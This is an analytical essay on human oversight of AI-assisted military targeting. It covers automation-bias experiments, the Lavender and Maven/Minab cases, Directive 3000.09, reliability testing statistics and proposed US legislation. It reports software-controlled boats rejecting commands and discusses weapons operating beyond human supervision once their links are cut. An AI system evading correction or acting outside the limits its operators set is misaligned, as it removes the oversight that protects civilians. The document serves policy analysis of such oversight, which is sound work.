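Researchers have tested how readily people accept wrong advice from a machine. They distinguish automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, from algorithm aversion, their tendency to reject it even when it is better than their own judgment.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had only 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The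 suggestion was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these percentages combine good and bad advice, so they measure how much people rely on a machine rather than how many of its errors they catch. Skill at the task seems to make people less dependent. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

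*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets training to be US Army officers at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

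Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and so had no advice to reject. If 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and got AI advice in four ninths of them, they got advice in about 524 easier rounds, whether or not they already agreed with it. The study counts 516, which is close to that total. Including rounds with prior agreement also makes the rates of switching to wrong advice too low, because someone who already shares the AI's mistake can't switch to it. The difference between cadets and civilians is still informative, though the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

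People did much worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online played drone operators in a simulation. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

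When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online, although it had told them it could make mistakes. Their accuracy in these trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, because their first judgments were usually right and the robot's objections were random. Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse than those who had identified enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a game.

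The cadets had a much better chance to check the machine, because they could compare the aircraft on their screen with a guide. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory of a brief glimpse, and those who were less sure of it deferred to the machine more often. Neither group represents targeting officers well, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures. Together, though, the studies suggest that reviewers may resist a machine's advice if they can check it, but will often follow advice no better than chance if they can't.

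The most realistic evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die, but more detailed information removed the difference (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

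This is useful evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to machines, though Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. But the study measured willingness to approve strikes, and a reviewer can be reluctant without being accurate, like the one in the table who rejects half of everything. If detailed explanations lead people to approve more strikes, oversight improves only if the additional strikes are on the right targets. An experiment also can't easily reproduce the conditions of reviewing a two-hundredth target during a long shift.

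Some of this influence does not depend on the adviser being a machine. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human adviser, then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 48% changed their answer, and the rate was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then argued the opposite, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked again.

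Two gaps in this research matter for autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues tested whether people accept bad advice, but not whether they fail to act when no alarm sounds, which is the danger for a supervisor who has to interrupt an automatic weapon. Participants also received wrong advice about half the time, whereas a real system may be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier literature review that found people make more such errors when the machine is consistently accurate. Under the review formula, if a machine's error rate falls from 10% to 5% but reviewers who used to catch half of the errors stop checking, the final error rate stays at 5%.

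### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known dispute about rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Lavender reportedly rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It is a targeting aid, not an autonomous weapon, because people ordered the attacks, but it is relevant here because its use involved a human in the loop on a very large scale.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. He had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the article, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

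The Israeli military denied this account. According to The Cove's article, the military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and rejected the reported figures as baseless. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, and lists automation bias among the challenges. The officers' account could be true even if the military follows this principle, because a commander can make a final decision in 20 seconds.

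Writers disagree about the figures. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) states the 20 seconds as fact, though it calls the 10% error rate "reported". Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the claim that checks took seconds was "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Both accounts could be partly true, because some officers may have checked much faster than others. The reported figures come from a few anonymous witnesses, and nobody outside the military can check them against its records.

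If the figures are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is a man catches an error only when the software has marked a woman, so it would miss nearly all of these errors. Even a review that caught a tenth of them would leave 3,330 people wrongly listed. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so these are not death counts.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one officer about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, 60 officers could finish in the same five weeks. An army at war might struggle to spare 60 people with the right training, but it would be possible, so a 20-second review would have been largely a matter of priorities. If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, people still made the important decision when they set the acceptable error rate, before any individual name came up.

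Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a greater danger than automation bias. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or attack everything. In his example, people identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. That is 18,250 a year, so if 1% are still wrong after review in both cases, the number of wrong targets rises from 1 to about 183. The destruction would grow even if every target were lawful. The argument is theoretical, as he acknowledges, and an army determined to destroy a city can do so without AI.

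### Maven and the school in Minab

Targeting software had to work at an even higher tempo in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven, made by the American company Palantir, is also a targeting aid rather than an autonomous weapon. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By July, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, put the total at 13,500 American strikes, almost all supported by Maven.

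A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have prepared many targets before the war. The small number of people such a system needs is more telling. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven with 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Working around the clock on 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people could give each target a combined 48 hours of work, while 20 people could give it 29 minutes. Not all of the 2,000 were checking targets, but any of them might have noticed a mistake.

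On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. But Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT, and a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all.

Some facts about the school are well established. Air Force Times reports that it stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. It is also fairly clear that the United States was responsible for the strike, although its government has not formally accepted responsibility. Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that an American military investigation had reached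 that conclusion and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November, Newsweek reported, so explanations of how the mistake happened come mostly from unnamed officials. Investigators submitted the findings to Central Command in April, KEYT reports. In July, an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school.

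The officials' accounts agree about the old data but differ about the role of AI:

- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The systems that should have passed the note on didn't communicate with one another.
- Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's targeting platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
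- The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people.
- Officials involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan (2026) summarises this report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that turns one of several causes into the only one.

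Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, thinks a person made the final decision, but this is his opinion rather than a finding. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's recent emphasis on protecting civilians.

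Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Palantir could be right even if the targeting process was unsound. Software that correctly processes an old record will recommend an old target, and a person who checks the recommendation against the same record will approve it. Without comparing new satellite images with old ones, the reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military, according to Semafor. Blaming either people or AI therefore misses much of the problem. If the accounts are accurate, people decided how much to rely on the database and whether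 to act on its warnings, and the speed of the campaign made checking seem time-consuming.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The wall and the website make that a strong argument. If checking each of 1,000 targets against a recent picture had taken 15 minutes, the checks would have taken 250 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 31 people. The army would also have needed enough recent pictures, which are much easier to get for a fixed building than for a moving launcher.

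### When the person makes the mistake

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin reverses the argument for human supervision by claiming that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, even if the enemy fires first. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could also record what other members of its unit do and combine information from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

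He claims only that machines should do better than people, not that they have to be perfect. That standard is reasonable, and people's record is poor enough to take it seriously. The ground survey in Iraq and the Kabul strike showed that experienced teams have killed civilians even when they had video and time to plan.

The USS Vincennes shootdown is a standard example of people misreading correct data. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the crew treated it as an attacking F-14 fighter.

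Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner, which is slightly too strong. The Navy's inquiry found that the system's data were correct, but the crew still had to interpret them in a few minutes during a battle. The case also doesn't show that an automatic Aegis would have held its fire, because that would have depended on the rules the crew had written. A rule to fire on any aircraft that approached from an Iranian airfield and didn't answer radio warnings could have covered the airliner.

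Arkin's argument is strongest for mistakes that come from fear or haste, like this one, and weaker for those that come from bad information. The people who approved the strike in Minab may have been calm, and a machine without fear would have made the same error with the same database. The argument also depends on software that can recognise surrender or tell a farmer with a tool from a fighter with a weapon, and the detectors described earlier did poorly on much easier tasks. Arkin accepts that such machines don't exist yet and has supported a moratorium on their use until they can meet the standard, rather than a permanent ban.

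The Vincennes case also suggests using machines to check people's decisions to attack. A human veto over the weapon could not have saved the airliner, because the crew wanted to fire. Software that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude could have warned them that they were wrong. A stricter system would require a person and a machine to agree before any attack. If each wrongly approves 10% of unlawful targets, and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of lawful targets, the pair will approve only 81% of those. Missing the other 19% is tolerable when the targets are warehouses, but not when they are missiles flying towards a ship.

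### Approval, meaningful human control and limits before launch

Requiring a person to approve each attack works well when the reviewer has a recent, independent view of the target and a few minutes to study it. It fails when either is missing, as Minab suggests, and no one can approve an attack once the drone has lost its link.

Meaningful human control is a broader idea, under which people must understand and influence an attack well enough to be responsible for it. More than 70 states supported a binding standard along these lines at talks in Geneva in March 2026, the Lieber Institute reports, while the United States prefers to speak of human judgment. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

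- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to spare ambulances, the weapon must behave differently when an ambulance drives up.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

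Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot. A ship's automatic gun over open sea can meet both, because it responds to what its captain cares about, such as whether an object is flying fast towards the ship, and the captain knows what it can't recognise. An approval procedure can fail both if an officer spends 20 seconds on a name without knowing how the software chose it, because the officer then understands very little about the attack being approved. A commander who knew about a 10% error rate and accepted it might still satisfy the tracing condition, but the software would fail to track the difference between a militant and a civilian for the 3,700 people it had wrongly marked.

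This account explains well why a signature isn't the same as control. It is less useful for deciding whether to field a particular weapon, because tracking is a matter of degree and the account sets no threshold. Even an ordinary artillery shell can't respond to an ambulance that arrives after firing. An army can apply the condition by testing specific cases, such as how often a drone breaks off its attack when an ambulance appears.

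Limits set before launch suit weapons that nobody can supervise during the attack. The commander fixes the area, the duration and the kinds of target, and perhaps the number of attacks, while there is still time to consult maps, recent pictures and a lawyer. The limits also keep working if the communications link fails, as long as the weapon can still determine its own position.

A drone wrongly flags more civilian vehicles when it searches a larger area or searches for longer. Suppose there are 5 civilian vehicles in every square kilometre and the software wrongly flags 2% of them. In a square 2 kilometres on a side, a drone encounters 20 civilian vehicles and wrongly flags 0.4 of them on average. In a square 10 kilometres on a side, it encounters 500 and wrongly flags 10. If 40 more vehicles drive into the smaller square every hour, a 15-minute search adds 0.2 wrong flags, and a four-hour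 search adds 3.2.

The review formula can include these limits:

wrong attacks = civilian objects the software examines × share it wrongly flags × share of those errors the reviewer approves

With a radio link and a reviewer who catches half of the errors, the 15-minute search of the smaller square would lead to 0.3 wrong attacks on average instead of 0.6. Without a link, no reviewer can catch errors, so the last term is 100% and only the limits and the software can prevent wrong attacks. A drone that explodes can make only one attack, but the calculation applies to a group of drones or to a single drone that returns for more ammunition.

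Limits on target type help most when the permitted targets are military by nature and easy to recognise, such as active air defence radars. They help less with trucks, which civilians also drive, and least with people, who can surrender while the weapon is on its way. Limits on area and duration also depend on what the commander knows about the place. In Minab, the missiles seem to have hit the site people had selected, so a narrower area would have made no difference.

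A 15-minute search of a small square leaves less time for information to go out of date, but somebody still has to look at the square shortly before launch. The commander also has to know how often the software flags the wrong objects in similar places. Supervisors can't measure this error rate during a battle, so the army has to measure it beforehand.

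## Testing, approval and limits before a unit is fielded

An army has to test a weapon to learn its error rate before a battle, and someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States was the first country to publish detailed rules for this. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. It covers design, testing, approval and use, but excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles. It binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

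### What the directive asks of people

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 reissue that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. According to Good Morning America (2026), President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions. That may have added to the confusion, since the directive has no such rule.

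The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. A commander who has checked a 2-kilometre square and sends a drone to search it for 15 minutes could therefore meet the standard, even though nobody approves the strike.

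American officials defend the vague word "appropriate" by arguing that the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a counter-drone weapon under heavy attack, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

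Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. Some flexibility makes sense, but the directive gives no example of too little judgment, so it is hard to prove that a weapon has failed the standard.

Its other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off by a clear procedure. The Patriot battery that shot down the Hornet in 2003 would probably not meet these requirements for operator control.

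### Who approves a weapon, and which weapons are exempt

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

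The first review covers the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The second covers the test results, the operators' training, a full legal review and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. For example, the army couldn't use a drone approved for attacking radars in a desert against trucks in a city without new approval.

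The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks and fire only at objects;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and fire only at objects;
- weapons such as jammers that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects.

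Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing and ordinary approval. The exemption for defending crewed bases would probably cover Patriot, even though its errors in 2003 are among the best-documented fatal failures of an automated weapon. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles will matter more as those vehicles spread, because an automatic gun that no senior official has reviewed could accompany a supply robot through a village.

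The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the armed force intends, so it may cover drones like the Altius that can do more than their procedures allow. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that requires senior approval unless that approval has been given. For such a drone, this rule may be the only thing that stops someone from changing a setting.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the directive's separate testing rules and the law of war still apply. Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a loophole, and a country at war could probably claim urgency for almost anything. Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about any waiver.

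Nobody outside the government can tell how strict the review is. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers. In 2023 another official declined to discuss individual weapons. A later law requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, so a few committees should know more than the public. As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports or official denials that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon of this kind.

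The 2023 version also softened some of the wording. The old procedures had to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the new ones must provide "sufficient confidence". The new text adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Human Rights Watch criticises both changes. The addition seems reasonable, since a weapon that never fires avoids the risk but has no use. But the directive gives no number for an acceptable level and leaves the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

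### The revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

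The memorandum emphasizes speed, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that searches for targets after losing its radio link can't meet that definition during its attack, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The new directive will have to restrict such drones or accept correction between flights as sufficient.

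Outside experts want the revision to address other issues. Just Security asks for a tighter definition of which "specific target groups" an operator may approve, while Bondar and Mande want the rules to cover command software as well as the drones it directs. Bondar and Mande also welcome the directive's first fixed schedule for revision, because AI changes so quickly.

Better wording will help only if programmes follow it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials say these projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

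### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an army wants fewer than 1 wrong engagement in 1,000. It runs *n* trials and sees no wrong engagement. If the true chance of one is *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before the clean record would be a stroke of luck with a chance below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately:

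*p* = 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the army therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no wrong engagements. The last column below uses the earlier example of an army with 500 engagements a week.

| Trials, all clean | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong engagements per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
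| 30 | 10% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

A company's demonstration of 30 perfect attacks to generals is weak evidence that its weapon is reliable. A weapon that is wrong 5% of the time would still have a 21% chance of the same perfect record.

If one trial goes wrong, the army needs about 4,740 trials in total instead of 3,000, and if two go wrong it needs about 6,300. It may prefer to fix the software after the first error, but then it has a new version and must restart the count.

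A weapon also has to be much better than the standard to pass reliably. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Manufacturers can fairly complain that such a test will reject some good weapons, but an army that shortens it will accept more bad ones.

Testers can run the trials without destroying 3,000 drones, because a drone without a warhead can fly over a test area, record what it would have attacked, land and fly again. They can also count objects instead of attacks. In the earlier example of a search area where 20 objects in 1,000 were military, the software could wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of the civilian ones. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 3,000 civilian objects without an error, and a drone could pass that many parked cars in a few days of flying over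 towns. The cars have to be different, because 3,000 video frames of one vehicle count as little more than a single trial.

This cheaper method works poorly for rare objects. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, the sample will contain only about three. Even if the unit makes no errors with those three, its error rate on ambulances could be as high as 63%. The army would know almost nothing about how the unit handles ambulances, even though it had plenty of data on family cars. It would have to hire ambulances and drive them through the test area in different places, light and weather until it had recorded enough encounters.

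### Changing weather, enemies and software

The results of the 3,000 trials apply to the setting in which they took place. Results from farmland in summer reveal little about how the weapon would perform in a snow-covered city. Testing it in three kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, by day and by night, would mean 24 settings and, at 3,000 trials each, 72,000 trials. An army could test fewer settings and forbid the weapon's use in the others. Commanders would then have a list of the places and conditions in which they may use the weapon, which is one of the more useful things a test can produce.

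Simulation could save money because a computer can run a million attacks overnight, but somebody has to show that the simulated world resembles the real one. Suppose testers repeat 300 of the simulated attacks in the field and the drone behaves as predicted every time. By the same rule, the simulation could still be wrong in up to 1% of cases. That is ten times the error rate the army is trying to rule out, so even a million simulated attacks without an error wouldn't prove that the drone's error rate is below 0.1%.

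Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving there are none. If a simulated drone attacks buses whenever the sun is low, testers can check for the same failure using a real drone and a real bus at sunset. A simulation could have revealed the fault that shut down the F-22s' computers at the international date line, but only if someone had thought to fly the simulated aircraft across it.

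Enemies cause a different problem because they can choose conditions that the tests didn't cover. Suppose a drone has passed its 3,000 trials and has a true error rate of 0.1% under test conditions. The enemy then finds a disguise that leads it to a wrong target half the time, and uses the disguise in a tenth of all engagements. The overall error rate rises to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times what the tests showed, and more trials without the disguise would not have predicted the increase.

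The directive recognises this danger and requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In practice, a team of soldiers and engineers tries to fool the weapon. If the team still hasn't succeeded after six months, that is encouraging, but no formula like 3/*n* can bound the chance that an enemy will think of a new way to do it.

Each software update makes much of the earlier test evidence out of date. If testers manage 20 field trials a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days. An army that updates its software every two weeks can run only 280 trials on each version, enough to show an error rate below about 1.1%. The directive requires weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, but also tests after each change to make sure that critical safety features haven't got worse. These requirements compete for time, though both are sensible, because an army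 has to respond to the enemy's new disguise without breaking something else.

To check an update, engineers can run the old and new versions on sensor recordings of, say, 10,000 encounters from earlier tests. If the two versions choose differently in 50 cases, people need to examine only those 50. This catches many accidental changes within hours. It can't catch errors in situations that nobody recorded, so the army would still need to run fresh trials of whatever the update was supposed to improve and monitor the first attacks closely.

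GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with those of leading companies, which get complex products to market quickly by testing in repeated rounds. It made 13 recommendations and concluded that wider use of the companies' practices could improve testing and speed up purchases. This is probably right for software, but the military may not learn of a weapon's errors as quickly as a company hears from customers about a faulty product, because the people best placed to report an error may be dead or behind enemy lines.

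### Failed boat trials and a smaller test office

Some recent American tests have gone badly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second autonomous boat hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea Technologies and Saronic had built the two boats. Weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person familiar with the events blamed software failures and human error. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, and L3Harris defended its product's safety.

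The Wall Street Journal reported that during a Navy exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen boats controlled through Anduril's Lattice software rejected commands and stopped in the water. Sailors warned in a report that such failures could lead to deaths. Anduril responded that the purpose of testing is to find failures.

Anduril has a point, because a boat that stops in the water off California does less harm than one that stops in a war, and testers can learn from it. Stopping is also often the safest response when software can't interpret a situation. But these failures were easy to see without expertise, and none involved the choice of a target. To find wrong target choices, testers have to compare the software's label with what each object really was, thousands of times. The press accounts also don't give the number of trials, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

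Someone independent of a weapons programme should do the counting, because the officials who run the programme want it to succeed. Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 for this reason. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and decides how much retesting an update needs.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Pentagon argued that much of the office's work duplicated that of other offices and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the department's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two thirds. The armed services run their own tests, so testing will continue, but the cuts leave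 fewer outsiders to judge whether those tests were hard enough, at a time when the department wants to buy far more autonomous weapons.

Manufacturers may fill part of the gap. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are taking a larger role in testing and overseeing products they profit from. Manufacturers know their software best, and the Pentagon should use their data. But a company can choose easy test conditions or stop counting results while they look good, and a table of results won't show either choice.

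Even a good test helps only if somebody acts on the result, as the Patriot shootings showed.

### What Congress may write into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence act. If enacted, only Congress could change them, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite a directive. Most of the text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Coons and Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

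The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. According to Liang, people would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end its attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that lets them take manual control, and a record of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

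The records and the register would be the most valuable parts, because engineers could learn from near misses before anyone dies. The register would still omit silent failures, because units can't report failures they don't detect.

Read strictly, the requirement for manual control would rule out any drone that keeps searching after jamming has cut its link, because nobody can take control of it. The committee probably doesn't intend that, since in the same draft it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. A lawyer for the department could argue that a drone that turns back when it loses its link is fail-safe enough. The committee would do better to state which functions a weapon may continue without a link, and for how long.

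The draft assigns the operational test office to check the weapons, but the administration has been cutting that office's staff and budget. In the summer it was also uncertain whether Congress would pass the draft. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it is less specific and leaves more to the department. The defence act for fiscal 2026 had already required a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models in general, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

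The new rules would also have to apply to new organisations. Vincent reports that the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command plans to discuss special buying powers with Congress by the end of 2026. The present directive requires testing no matter how the department buys a weapon, and Congress could attach the same condition to any new powers.

### When a supplier sets the limits

A company can restrict how an army uses its software, for example by writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse certain tasks, or cutting off access. Anthropic's contract terms did not allow the Pentagon to use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

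On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes how the dispute grew. The armed forces reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about the department's use of Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to block uses it disliked. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models, but Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

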